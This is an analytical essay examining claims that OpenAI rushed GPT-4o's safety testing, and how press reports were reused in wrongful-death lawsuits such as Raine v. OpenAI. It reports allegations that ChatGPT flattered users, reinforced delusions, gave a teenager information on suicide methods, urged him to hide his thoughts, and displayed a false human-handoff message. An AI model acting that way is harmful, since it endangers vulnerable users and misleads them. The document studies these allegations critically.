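Witnesses to the test week described a shortage of time more than of money. OpenAI paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to keep evaluators ready in different cities, according to the preparedness representative. But Kahn and colleagues reported that constant pressure to launch products was straining the safety and research teams' ability to keep up, which gives some support to the staffing part of the claim about resources.

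The evidence on computing power concerns Leike's research team instead. On 21 May 2024, days after his thread, Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (2024) cited sources who said OpenAI had never delivered the promised share. Their claim goes further than Leike's, but they may have been his colleagues, so the report may repeat his complaint in more detail.

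Some evidence also supports the innocent explanation that everyone at OpenAI was short of computing power. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, wrote on X that he and Zoph had had "a fierce conflict about compute" over the work that became o1, a model OpenAI launched in September 2024. If people building the next flagship product were fighting over computing power too, a refusal to a safety team doesn't necessarily mean the company had singled it out. OpenAI still built o1, though, and it dissolved Superalignment.

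In October 2024 Kahn and colleagues wrote that nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers had resigned in six months. This appears to be based on Kokotajlo's August count, which covered only AGI safety staff and put the loss at about 14. OpenAI credited more than 40 people with safety, preparedness and policy work on GPT-4o alone, so those departures, though serious, were not half of everyone who worked on safety.

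### Whether the pattern continued

In July 2024 OpenAI promised its testers more time, but two months later Kahn and colleagues reported similar trouble over o1. Some staff thought o1 was too inconsistent and not safe enough to release, according to one source, but Altman wanted it out quickly to impress investors in a funding round. The same source said many teams under Murati were convinced the model was not ready but had their objections "overruled". After launching a preview, OpenAI was still refining the model's helpfulness and safety, work it normally finishes before launch.

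This report comes closest to the override claim because it describes people who objected to a launch beforehand and were overruled. The account of GPT-4o does not go as far, since the safety teams objected to the date and, as far as anyone has reported, expected the model to pass. The Raines' lead lawyer has said he expects to prove that the safety team objected to GPT-4o's release itself, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* (2025).

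Even for o1, the objections mixed safety with product quality, and the source did not describe any particular danger. Two members of the OpenAI board's safety committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, said the release had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations". They were more independent than a spokesperson, but they were vouching for a process they were responsible for overseeing.

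In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its testing again. Testers had up to six months with GPT-4. According to Windows Central's summary of the report, testing had become less thorough, staff had less time and fewer resources to find dangers, and the company wanted to release models faster because demand had grown. One person familiar with the testing called this "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster".

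Comparing GPT-4's six months with GPT-4o's one week is not quite fair to OpenAI. The six months were the whole period in which people could evaluate GPT-4, and the equivalent for GPT-4o is closer to the ten weeks between the start of red teaming and the launch. GPT-4o also arguably needed less testing because less about it was unknown. It roughly matched an existing model on English text and code, and METR found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the ability to act autonomously. That argument weakens as models become more capable, which is why the FT's sources were worried.

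Windows Central's article also repeats the quotations about the launch party and about having "failed at the process", which the Post had published nine months earlier. They are not testimony from a second witness. The FT report adds other people's statements about later models, which support the schedule claim more as a description of OpenAI's habits than as an account of what happened in May 2024.

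OpenAI did later delay a launch for safety reasons. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company postponed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 while it strengthened its security. By then, OpenAI's systems had hacked other companies, 15 Republican state attorneys general had told the company that it might have broken the law, and a congressman wanted Altman to testify. By contrast, when GPT-4o launched in May 2024, nobody outside the company knew that its testers had asked for more time.

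## What the complaints allege, and where each allegation comes from

By the summer of 2025, newspapers had reported most of what outsiders know about the testing of GPT-4o. Families' lawyers then used those reports in lawsuits, so an account that began with a few anonymous employees now appears repeatedly in court documents. A complaint opens a civil suit and sets out what the plaintiffs believe happened and which laws they think the defendant broke. In these complaints, the conversations with ChatGPT come from the users' own records, while most of the allegations about OpenAI's decisions come from the press or from Leike.

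### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four and a half months after their son Adam died. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

The parents allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it by late autumn. Their lawyers at Edelson PC quote conversations in which, they say, ChatGPT gave him information about methods of suicide, urged him to hide his thoughts from his family, and offered to draft a note to his parents. The parents are suing for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death, and seek damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors. The defendants include unnamed employees who allegedly overrode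 recommendations to delay the launch, and unnamed investors who allegedly pushed for an early launch.

The family amended the complaint on 22 October. A summary their side prepared for journalists, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), described the change as a move from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". The new material alleges that OpenAI twice removed protections for suicidal users to keep people talking. This charge is much more serious than one of hurried testing, and it is one of the few in the complaint that outsiders can check, because OpenAI published the rules involved.

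### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that Adam had told the chatbot he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it.

OpenAI's argument that Adam misused ChatGPT drew the most criticism. Its lawyers attributed the harm, in whole or in part, to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot, as quoted by TechSpot. According to Gizmodo, they pointed out that OpenAI's terms bar anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, and bar everyone from using it for self-harm or getting round its safety measures. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's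 suicide* summarises their further argument that Adam had repeatedly disguised his intentions to avoid the chatbot's warnings.

Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

If Adam did hide his purpose, that matters, because it would mean the safeguards had some effect and he worked to defeat them. But "unforeseeable" is hard to defend, because OpenAI had asked outside testers to look at self-harm before GPT-4o's launch, and the rules it published in February 2025 include an example reply to a user who writes that they may kill themselves. OpenAI may have given the sentence less thought than it seems, since defendants often list every defence they might later want.

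According to press reports, OpenAI's answer addresses what caused the death and who is to blame. OpenAI could be right on both points and still have rushed its testing, so the answer does little to confirm or refute the schedule claim. The Decoder also noted that an OpenAI developer had recently called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned". He was looking back on the model, so his remark does not show what anyone knew in May 2024.

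OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the Raine family had published selective portions of the chats, which needed more context. It gave the transcripts to the court under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on the rest.

### The suits that followed

On 6 November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Four concerned people who died by suicide, and three concerned people who survived what their lawyers describe as delusions or breakdowns. According to the amended complaint that Tech Justice Law Project (2025) published, one survivor, Jacob Irwin, came to believe he had found a theory allowing faster-than-light travel and spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities. Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, allegedly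 suffered delusions that damaged his finances and reputation. OpenAI said in late November that it was reviewing the new filings.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. In December her estate sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid beliefs about her. Soelberg's estate also sued. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it would review the filings. Misuse would be harder to argue against Adams's estate, because she was not the person using ChatGPT.

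The same is true of an anonymous woman who sued in April 2026. She alleges that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to produce false clinical-style reports portraying her as dangerous, then sent them to her family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). Further suits followed in June. OpenAI had already said it expected new cases and would handle them with care and respect for the people involved.

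The wording of the complaints shows how closely they depend on one another. Irwin's lawyers blame an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing and rush ChatGPT onto the market", and almost the same sentence appears in Brooks's complaint, also published by Tech Justice Law Project (2025). Lawyers often reuse text, and there is nothing improper in it, but the two complaints should count as one statement about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. Suppose a reader starts at even odds on the schedule claim and treats the Raine complaint and the seven November suits as eight independent accounts, each three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The reader would reach odds of 3^8, or 6,561 to 1. If all eight rest on the same press reports, the odds should be only about 3 to 1, and a reader who has already counted the press reports should not raise the odds again for the complaints.

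Retelling has also introduced a mistake. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that safety researchers warned about shiny products, that Altman promised to do more, and that OpenAI did not follow through. "Instead", it continues, Altman overruled his safety team, squeezed the testing into a week and rushed GPT-4o to market. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) has nearly the same passage.

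OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, four days before Leike's thread and Altman's reply, so rushing that launch could not have broken the promise Altman made on 17 May. A fair version of the charge would look at what OpenAI did afterwards, such as its handling of the o1 launch that September.

### Tracing the account of the launch

The Raine complaint covers the launch in paragraphs 96 to 103. The lawyers allege everything beyond the parents' own experience "upon information and belief", meaning the plaintiffs believe it but do not know it first-hand. Only paragraph 97 mentions reports as a source, but most of the other allegations are easy to match with something already public.

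| Paragraph | Allegation | Likely source | What would be new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | Altman moved the launch forward to 13 May to beat Google | Press accounts of the race with Google | An earlier plan to launch later in 2024 |
| 97 | OpenAI cut months of planned testing to one week | "According to reports", chiefly the Washington Post's | A plan for months of testing |
| 98 | Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time, and OpenAI planned a party before the results were in | The Post for the party; Kahn and colleagues for a refusal, but by Murati | Altman's personal role |
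| 99 | The preparedness team called the process "squeezed", and employees were dismayed | The Post | Nothing |
| 100 | The launch caused an "exodus" of safety researchers, including Sutskever | Public resignations, with the cause inferred | Evidence of why they left |
| 101 | Leike's words on shiny products and computing power | His thread of 17 May 2024 | Nothing |
| 102 | Saunders saw safety work that was "rushed and not very solid" | His podcast interview, which the Post quoted | Nothing |
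| 103 | Altman brushed aside the resignations on the day Adam died | A public interview at the TED conference | Nothing |

Paragraph 101 is the warning itself, so it cannot confirm it. Paragraphs 97 and 99 repeat what the Post's sources said, and paragraph 102 repeats Saunders, who had left OpenAI by then. The complaints add almost nothing to the public evidence on the test week.

The lawyers also omit some details that help OpenAI. In paragraph 99 they quote the preparedness representative's admission that the process was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it", but leave out his view that a week had been long enough to finish the tests. They add that OpenAI's framework called for outside auditors and highly qualified evaluators "for high-risk systems", but OpenAI had rated GPT-4o medium. This criticism holds only if the rating was wrong, as one source told Kahn and colleagues. OpenAI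 denied that it was.

In paragraph 101, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI "systematically failed" to give the safety team adequate resources. They then quote Leike, but his sentence begins with "Sometimes". The stronger claim comes from Fortune's unnamed sources.

The "exodus" in paragraph 100 refers to real departures, but their dates and the reasons people gave make it doubtful that the launch caused them. The lawyers also get the timing wrong in paragraph 93, where they say Altman decided in November 2023 to release ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses. OpenAI had launched it that August. The error doesn't affect the account of how Adam died, but it suggests that nobody checked the corporate history as carefully as the chats.

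Paragraph 103 is accurate, but it describes a striking coincidence rather than evidence. Altman was making OpenAI's usual case for early release, that it brings feedback while the stakes are relatively low, and he would have made it on any other day. The stakes were already high for the families, which is a fair criticism of the theory but not a new fact about the launch.

### What would be new if the lawyers proved it

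A few allegations go beyond anything in the press. The most important, which is not in those eight paragraphs, is that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release of GPT-4o and that Sutskever quit over it. Edelson has said he expects to show this to a jury.

An objection to the release itself would support the override claim much more than the reported objections to the timetable do, because a team can ask for another month without believing that the product is dangerous. If the team said the model should not go out because of what it does to users, and managers released it unchanged, that would be close to the worst version of what critics suspect. The subject of the objection would also matter. An objection over persuasion or biological weapons, the subjects of the compressed tests, would show that OpenAI overrode its testers, but not that it ignored a danger to someone like Adam.

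Sutskever's reasons for leaving would matter because, as chief scientist, he could see what most employees could not. But he had voted to fire Altman six months earlier, so he had ample reason to leave whatever happened that spring. If he left because of GPT-4o, his account would be valuable mainly for the details behind his decision. The Lines complaint quotes him on Altman's "consistent pattern of lying" and quotes Murati, the former technology chief, on Altman "creating chaos". These are serious criticisms of Altman's honesty with colleagues, but they don't describe how anyone tested the model.

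Murati is an important witness on whether Altman personally overruled staff, because Kahn and colleagues attributed the refusal to her. She may have been passing on Altman's decision, which would fit both accounts, or the lawyers may have attributed the refusal to Altman because he was the defendant whose name they had. An email from Altman setting the date after he heard the request would settle the question, as would a planning document with a later launch date. The planning document would also make the schedule claim much stronger than it is now by showing that OpenAI gave up testing time it had meant to use.

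I can't match the allegation that investors demanded an early launch to any public source. The family's lawyers do not yet know who the investors were or which employees supposedly bypassed the testing rules. Plaintiffs often begin this way and fill in names once the other side hands over its documents, but the missing names mean the family was inferring much of this when it sued.

Paragraph 124 contains one more potentially damaging allegation. "On information and belief", the lawyers write, OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in conversations involving mental health crises after May 2024, and the company loosened its safeguards again anyway. If that is true, OpenAI knew about the danger well before Adam died. The allegation is hard to reconcile with the New York Times's finding that OpenAI was not yet monitoring conversations for signs of psychological distress in spring 2025. The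 raw data may still have existed without anyone having added it up, since the lawyers say OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages.

Altman made his estimate of 1,500 suicides a week after this period, and he calculated it from the world's suicide rate rather than counting cases in OpenAI's records. The press summary nevertheless lists it as one of the red flags from the period.

### Whether OpenAI removed its safeguards

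In paragraphs 115 to 132, the lawyers allege that ChatGPT originally had to refuse any discussion of suicide, that OpenAI dropped this rule five days before launching GPT-4o, and that it weakened the remaining protection in February 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) reported the second charge. The three documents involved are public and support only part of the lawyers' account.

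The 2022 guidelines told the reader to provide a refusal, such as "I can't answer that", when a user requested inappropriate content. One category of inappropriate content was self-harm, defined as "content that promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". The lawyers conclude that ChatGPT had to refuse "any discussion of suicide or self-harm".

That rule is much wider than the one in the text. Someone who writes that he has felt hopeless since his grandmother died is not requesting content that promotes self-harm. The word "depicts" helps the lawyers to some extent, as it could cover a neutral description of an act, but a person can talk about suicidal feelings at length without asking for such a description.

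The guidelines were also instructions for human reviewers. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) explained that reviewers used them to rate possible replies, and that the model generalised from those ratings. OpenAI compared this to training a dog, and wrote that a model's behaviours are "not programmed explicitly". So the lawyers are wrong to say that the guidelines "programmed" ChatGPT to refuse, and a rule for reviewers is only indirect evidence of what the chatbot did.

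In 2023, OpenAI published only the part of its guidelines on political and controversial topics. It may have had separate instructions on users in distress. The published part is dated July 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out, and Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had updated it in December. It can't show that the same rule stayed in force until May 2024, as the lawyers allege. Chat logs from 2023 would be better evidence because they would show whether ChatGPT cut off people who mentioned suicide.

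OpenAI's *Model Spec* (May 2024) told the assistant to give users with mental health problems "a space" to "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support, and offer crisis resources. It also said the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation", and included a rule that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm".

According to the lawyers, staying in the conversation became the "primary directive" and the ban came second, but the document ranks the ban higher. The ban is a rule that users and developers cannot override. The guidance on mental health is a default they can override, and it refers the reader back to the ban.

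The timing is also a problem for the lawyers. OpenAI published this text on 8 May as a first draft and wrote that it had "not yet used" it in its current form, so the text can hardly have changed the model that OpenAI launched on 13 May. Parts of it came from documents OpenAI had already used in training, but nobody has established when that use began.

**The Model Spec of February 2025.** OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) introduced a section called "Do not generate disallowed content" that does not include self-harm. The lawyers present this as the removal of suicide from a list of banned subjects. The 2024 version had no such list, but its self-harm rule came directly after its rule on dangerous information. In 2025, the rule on dangerous information went into the new section, and the self-harm rule moved to a section called "Take extra care in risky situations".

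OpenAI kept the wording and force of its rule that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The rule has the highest level of authority in the document, the same as the rule on copyright. The accompanying example shows a refusal, an expression of concern and a crisis line. In the press summary, the family's side says OpenAI "downgraded" the ban to an instruction to try to prevent imminent harm. That instruction is a separate rule, illustrated with a gas leak and unsafe scaffolding, and the family's lawyers acknowledge in paragraph 130 of the complaint that the ban remained.

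The lawyers are right on the narrower point that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to stay in these conversations. In February, it strengthened the instruction not to change or quit them from "should not" to "should never." The document marks a reply as a violation if it says only "I am not a therapist" and gives a hotline number. It makes no exception for a person who comes back for months and keeps getting worse.

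They also call the two instructions an "unresolvable contradiction", and Edelson told Time that a computer given contradictory rules will have problems. The document's text resolves the conflict by ranking the ban above the guidance on mental health. But a model learns from examples and doesn't apply a ranking of rules, so one trained hard to be supportive might well keep supporting someone past the point where it should refuse. That hypothesis about training is plausible, but nobody can test it by reading the rules.

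The rush to launch GPT-4o cannot explain another supposed contradiction that the lawyers blame on it. They say the rules required ChatGPT to assume good intentions but forbade it to ask users what they meant. The May 2024 document told the assistant to ask clarifying questions when a request was unclear. The ban on asking about intent appears in the February 2025 version, nine months after the launch, in a passage on illegal behaviour.

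If the quotations in the complaint are accurate, ChatGPT broke OpenAI's rules under either version of the Model Spec. OpenAI admitted in the February document that its models in use did "not yet fully reflect" it. OpenAI probably did not dismantle safeguards deliberately, but wrote an adequate rule and shipped a model that did not keep to it over long conversations. That failure may be just as relevant to Leike's warning, which was about the processes meant to catch such failures.

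The lawyers also point to a sharp rise in Adam's use of ChatGPT after February. By their count, 1.6% of his few dozen messages a day in January contained self-harm language, compared with 17% of his 300 a day in April. If "a few dozen" means 40, messages with self-harm language rose from fewer than one a day to about 50.

These counts must use a broad definition of self-harm language, because fifty messages a day for the first eleven days of April comes to about 550, more than the 377 that OpenAI's software allegedly flagged over the whole period. The rise also has several possible causes. Adam's condition was worsening, the flags had already started in December, and OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in late March. One person's messages aren't enough to separate these from the effect of a change in a document. OpenAI could do so by checking whether conversations of this kind rose among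 its users generally after February.

### Whether a chatbot should refuse to talk about suicide

Even if the old rule had been as strict as the lawyers say, dropping it would not necessarily have made ChatGPT less safe. Clinicians usually advise talking about suicidal thoughts. The US National Institute of Mental Health tells people worried about someone to ask directly about such thoughts, listen, help keep the person safe and connect them with support. It also says that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts or behaviour. A person who tells someone and hears "I can't answer that" may well not try to tell anyone again.

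OpenAI makes much the same case. It believes ChatGPT can offer a supportive space and guide people towards friends, family or professionals, and by August 2025 it was working with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries. But the clinical advice assumes a helper who can act, such as a friend who can come over or a doctor who can arrange urgent care. A chatbot can listen indefinitely while nothing else happens, and talking to it may replace talking to someone who could help.

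The lawyers' argument is therefore stronger when it concerns what ChatGPT should do after listening. In paragraph 106 they say that a reasonable system would have recognised an emergency, suggested help, alerted the authorities and ended the discussion. Clinicians would probably agree with much of this, but not with ending the discussion, which could leave someone alone in a crisis. Alerting the authorities also raises hard questions about privacy and false alarms, given how many users mention suicide each week.

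On the day the Raines sued, researchers from the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research group, published a study of how ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer questions about suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that all three needed "further refinement" and were inconsistent when a request was less extreme but could still hurt someone. The study is independent of both sides, and it suggests that the difficulty is with messages that fall between a plea for comfort and a request for instructions, where a simple rule to refuse or to engage is sometimes wrong.

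The instruction not to quit the conversation is poor evidence of motive, because a company might write it either to keep users online or to follow the advice of suicide-prevention experts. The lawyers say OpenAI chose it for engagement, but they quote no memo or message giving that reason.

### Which version each person used

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, and OpenAI began releasing the flattering GPT-4o update on 24 April. In paragraph 87 of the complaint, the lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous" as if it described the model Adam used, but OpenAI was writing about the later update.

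This does not clear the earlier versions. In his last two weeks Adam was probably using GG, the late-March version, which was one of the updates Altman complained about. Cheng and colleagues also found heavy flattery in the version from November 2024. But the family needs to rely on evidence like this, and on the chats, rather than on an apology for a later version.

The May 2024 launch was also further from Adam's death than the complaint suggests. He started using ChatGPT four months after the launch, and OpenAI changed the model more than once in between. The lawyers would have to show whether a rushed test of the first version missed a fault that survived every update, or whether a later update introduced the fault.

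For the other plaintiffs, the dates of the conversations matter more than the dates of the suits.

| Date of conversation | What ChatGPT used |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 to late March 2025 | Successive versions of GPT-4o |
| Late March to 24 April 2025 | GG |
| 24 to 29 April 2025 | The flattering update, alongside GG as the change took effect |
| 29 April to 7 August 2025 | GG again, with an adjusted system prompt |
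| 7 August 2025 to 13 February 2026 | GPT-5 and its successors by default, with GPT-4o soon available again to paying customers |
| After 13 February 2026 | Newer models, with GPT-4o only in some business and education chatbots until 3 April |

The people whose deaths led to the November suits died in the summer of 2025, and Soelberg killed his mother and himself days before GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Those cases fall mostly in the fourth row. NBC News reported in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* that the November plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of giving too little attention to safety when it released the same model Adam used.

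These later cases are weaker evidence about the May 2024 test week, which took place more than a year earlier, but potentially stronger evidence about how OpenAI acted on what it knew. On 2 May 2025, OpenAI publicly linked flattery to mental health risks, yet it kept GG as the default for three more months. That criticism cannot apply to Adam's case, because he died before OpenAI publicly made that link.

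A suit filed in 2026 can still concern GPT-4o, as the stalking case does, because people sue months or years after the events. But a free user whose conversations began after 7 August 2025 would have used a different model, and so would nearly everyone after 13 February 2026. For them, neither the week of testing nor the flattering update explains what ChatGPT wrote. Their lawyers would need evidence about how OpenAI tested GPT-5 or its successors. OpenAI tested those models for sycophancy and in long conversations, which it apparently did not do for GPT-4o.

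## What a complaint can and cannot establish

The same account of GPT-4o's testing can appear in a dozen court documents without having been thoroughly checked. California lawyers must look into the facts before they sue, but the duty is modest, and they can file without a sworn statement from any witness. Better evidence comes later, if at all, because most suits end before a jury decides anything.

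### What a lawyer's signature means

Under the California Code's *Code of Civil Procedure Section 128.7* (2023), a lawyer who signs a complaint certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its factual allegations have evidentiary support. Lawyers may include allegations they cannot support yet if they specifically identify those allegations and think that more investigation or discovery will probably supply the evidence. Discovery is the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Neither lawyer nor client normally has to swear that the complaint is true.

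Judges can punish lawyers who break this rule, for example by making them pay the other side's fees. But the other side must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the allegation, and the penalty can't exceed what is needed to deter a repeat. The Daily Journal reports that good faith is no excuse under the federal rule on which California modelled its own. In *Peake v. Underwood*, a California Court of Appeal case, an estate agent invoked the California rule to seek sanctions against a home buyer and her lawyer after more than a year of litigation over defective subfloors.

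The rule mainly deters lawyers from inventing things. It allows allegations based on a newspaper's interviews, so the Raines' lawyers had an adequate basis for alleging a week of testing once they had read the Washington Post. They could have signed the same allegation whether or not the Post's sources were right, so their signature adds little evidence for the claim about the schedule.

The phrase "upon information and belief" also does little to show how well supported an allegation is. Edelson PC's lawyers apply it to everything outside the parents' own experience, including Adam's chats, which they have, and Altman's reasons for choosing a launch date, which they can only infer. They repeat the phrase in paragraph 124, about OpenAI's internal data on users in crisis, perhaps because they had less evidence there or perhaps out of habit. California courts accept such pleading when plaintiffs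 have some information that leads them to believe the allegation, because the defendant often holds the facts.

Other lawyers have stated the single week of testing as fact, but their firmer wording does not show that they have learned more. The introduction to the Carrier complaint, which Tech Justice Law Project published, omits the "according to reports" that the Raines' lawyers attached to the claim. Jay Edelson also told Time, without qualification, that OpenAI "did a week of testing instead of months of testing".

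California's litigation privilege, in section 47(b) of the Civil Code, also protects people from defamation suits over what they write in court papers. It covers statements connected to the case even if they are false and malicious, so that people can go to court without fear of a second suit. The main exception is an action for malicious prosecution, which a defendant can bring only after winning the original case. A lawyer can allege in a complaint that Altman personally overruled his safety staff without the libel risk an editor would face in printing it, so Altman's failure to sue over the allegation is no evidence that it is true.

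Courts give an unsworn complaint little weight even against the person who filed it. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), a passenger sued the manufacturer of a vehicle that had plunged into a canyon. The manufacturer wanted to tell the jury that his earlier complaint had blamed the driver's drunkenness. The trial judge refused to allow it, and the Supreme Court of California agreed, partly because the passenger had not sworn to that complaint and nobody had shown that he had seen it or supplied its contents.

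### Chats, inferences and motives

The quoted chats are the strongest part of these complaints, because OpenAI has its own copies and would soon catch a misquotation. The figures drawn from the chats are also easy to check. The Raines' lawyers write that Adam sent more than 300 messages on one day and that he and ChatGPT exchanged more than 650 a day at the peak. The two numbers are consistent, since the second includes ChatGPT's replies.

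According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide in mid-2025, allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing him over to a human when no handoff took place. This allegation can also be checked, since the log would show whether the message appeared and OpenAI's engineers could say whether ChatGPT was able to make the handoff.

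Quotations from OpenAI's published documents are just as easy to check, but the lawyers' inferences from them need more care. In paragraph 121, the Raines' lawyers write that in May 2024 OpenAI eliminated its rule on refusing to discuss suicide, but in paragraph 164 they date the removal to February 2025. They also treat OpenAI's August 2025 post about safeguards weakening in long conversations as an admission that it hid a dangerous flaw, and later call the same explanation "a distraction meant to conceal the real problem". Plaintiffs are allowed to plead alternatives like these because they do not yet know which one the evidence will support. A reader who accepts them all will believe more than the lawyers could hope to prove.

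Claims about motive are usually the weakest in a complaint. The lawyers point out that OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year, but it could have risen as much after a successful launch that followed thorough testing.

To show that OpenAI knew of specific dangers, they quote a remark by Altman that teenagers were treating ChatGPT like a therapist and that OpenAI had yet to figure this out. He said this on a podcast in July 2025, three months after Adam died, and he was talking about whether such conversations should have the same legal confidentiality as those with a therapist. OpenAI's leaders may still have known of the danger, but the quotation is poor evidence that they did.

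### The week of testing, from complaint to verdict

The Raines' complaint showed only that their lawyers believed the reports of a single week of testing and would try to prove them. OpenAI's answer added little. *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, describes it as a general denial, which disputes every allegation at once. If so, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI denies that the tests took a week, that it had planned to spend months on them, or that Altman wanted to beat Google. The article also lists OpenAI's defences, including causation, misuse and Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. None of these three depends on how long anyone tested the model.

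A defendant can also file a demurrer, which argues that the complaint fails in law even if every fact it alleges is true. To rule on it, a judge would assume that OpenAI cut months of testing to a week and ask whether the law then gives the family a remedy. The judge need not accept bare conclusions, such as the lawyers' statement that the deadline made proper testing "impossible". Whichever side won, the public would know no more about the tests than before, because the ruling would rest on assumed facts.

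Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes two early rulings in which the judge did not have to decide whether the product was dangerous. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over her son's death, a federal judge let claims about the design of an OpenAI rival's chatbot go forward in May 2025, and the parties later settled before the court reached the merits. In *De Leon v. DraftKings*, another judge dismissed claims that a gambling company had addicted its customers, because New York law requires a physical injury.

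Lawyers sometimes disagree about what these early rulings decided. Mondaq says *Garcia* left open whether the chatbot was a "product," while National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court found it was one.

Discovery is the first stage likely to settle what happened in May 2024. The National Law Review expects the plaintiffs to ask for OpenAI's safety evaluations, red-teaming records and messages about its product plans. If OpenAI ever planned a later launch date, the plan should turn up in discovery, and the test logs would show how much testing the company gave up. Lawyers could also question Altman and Murati under oath about who refused the extension.

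But the two sides might know the answer long before the public does. Companies usually obtain an order that keeps their internal documents confidential, and most of what they hand over never enters the court file. In early 2026 twelve of the state suits, including the Raines', went to one San Francisco judge as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the order with the motion behind it, and cautions that such a motion is partisan. Grouping the cases decided nothing about their merits. The plaintiffs will probably work from the same documents, though, so a planning memo that turned up in all twelve cases would still be only one piece of evidence.

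Summary judgment would probably be more informative. At that stage, a defendant argues that the evidence is so one-sided that no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff, and the plaintiff can no longer rely on the complaint. Newspaper stories are not enough either, because they are hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they describe. The family would need a document or a witness willing to be named.

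California also requires the side seeking summary judgment to list the facts it considers undisputed, and the other side must respond to each one. If the list included the length of the testing, the public might learn OpenAI's position on it. But OpenAI could base its motion entirely on causation and never mention the tests.

The public would hear the witnesses at trial, and their testimony could reveal more than the verdict would. Jurors answer questions on a form, such as whether a defect was a substantial factor in a death, and nine of the twelve have to agree. Unless the form includes a question about the testing, they could find for the family even if some of them doubted that OpenAI rushed the launch.

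A settlement would leave the question where it stood, usually with no admission and often with the documents still confidential. The price would not reveal much either. A defendant who wants to avoid trial might pay up to roughly

chance of losing × likely award + cost of a trial

In a hypothetical case where a trial costs $2 million, a company with a 5% chance of losing $200 million and one with a 50% chance of losing $20 million would both pay up to $12 million to settle. Their settlements would look the same, even though only the first company has a strong defence.

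### Winning a case and confirming the warning

The day after the Raines sued, Edelson told Fortune (2025) that the case would "put on trial" whether OpenAI and Altman had rushed a dangerous product to market to win the AI race. He may well present it to a jury that way, but the legal questions are narrower, and jurors could answer most of them without deciding whether Leike was right.

The main claim is strict product liability. The 1963 California decision *Greenman v. Yuba Power* established this doctrine (the decision is included in CALI's *Strict Products Liability*, a law textbook chapter). A manufacturer is liable if it sells a product knowing that customers will use it without checking for defects, and a defect then injures someone. The injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

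The Raines' lawyers argue that GPT-4o's design was defective under both of California's tests. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits, and once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove otherwise. OpenAI could therefore lose by failing to prove that GPT-4o's benefits were great enough, even if it had tested the model for a year.

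| Legal claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Bearing on the warning if the plaintiff wins |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the design | A defect that caused the injury | Supports half of the harm claim, since the cause of the defect does not matter |
| Strict liability for failure to warn | A danger that the company knew or could have known about, no adequate warning, and an injury as a result | Some support for the override claim if the jury finds that the company knew |
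| Negligence | A lack of reasonable care that caused the injury | Supports the schedule claim if the lack of care was in the testing |
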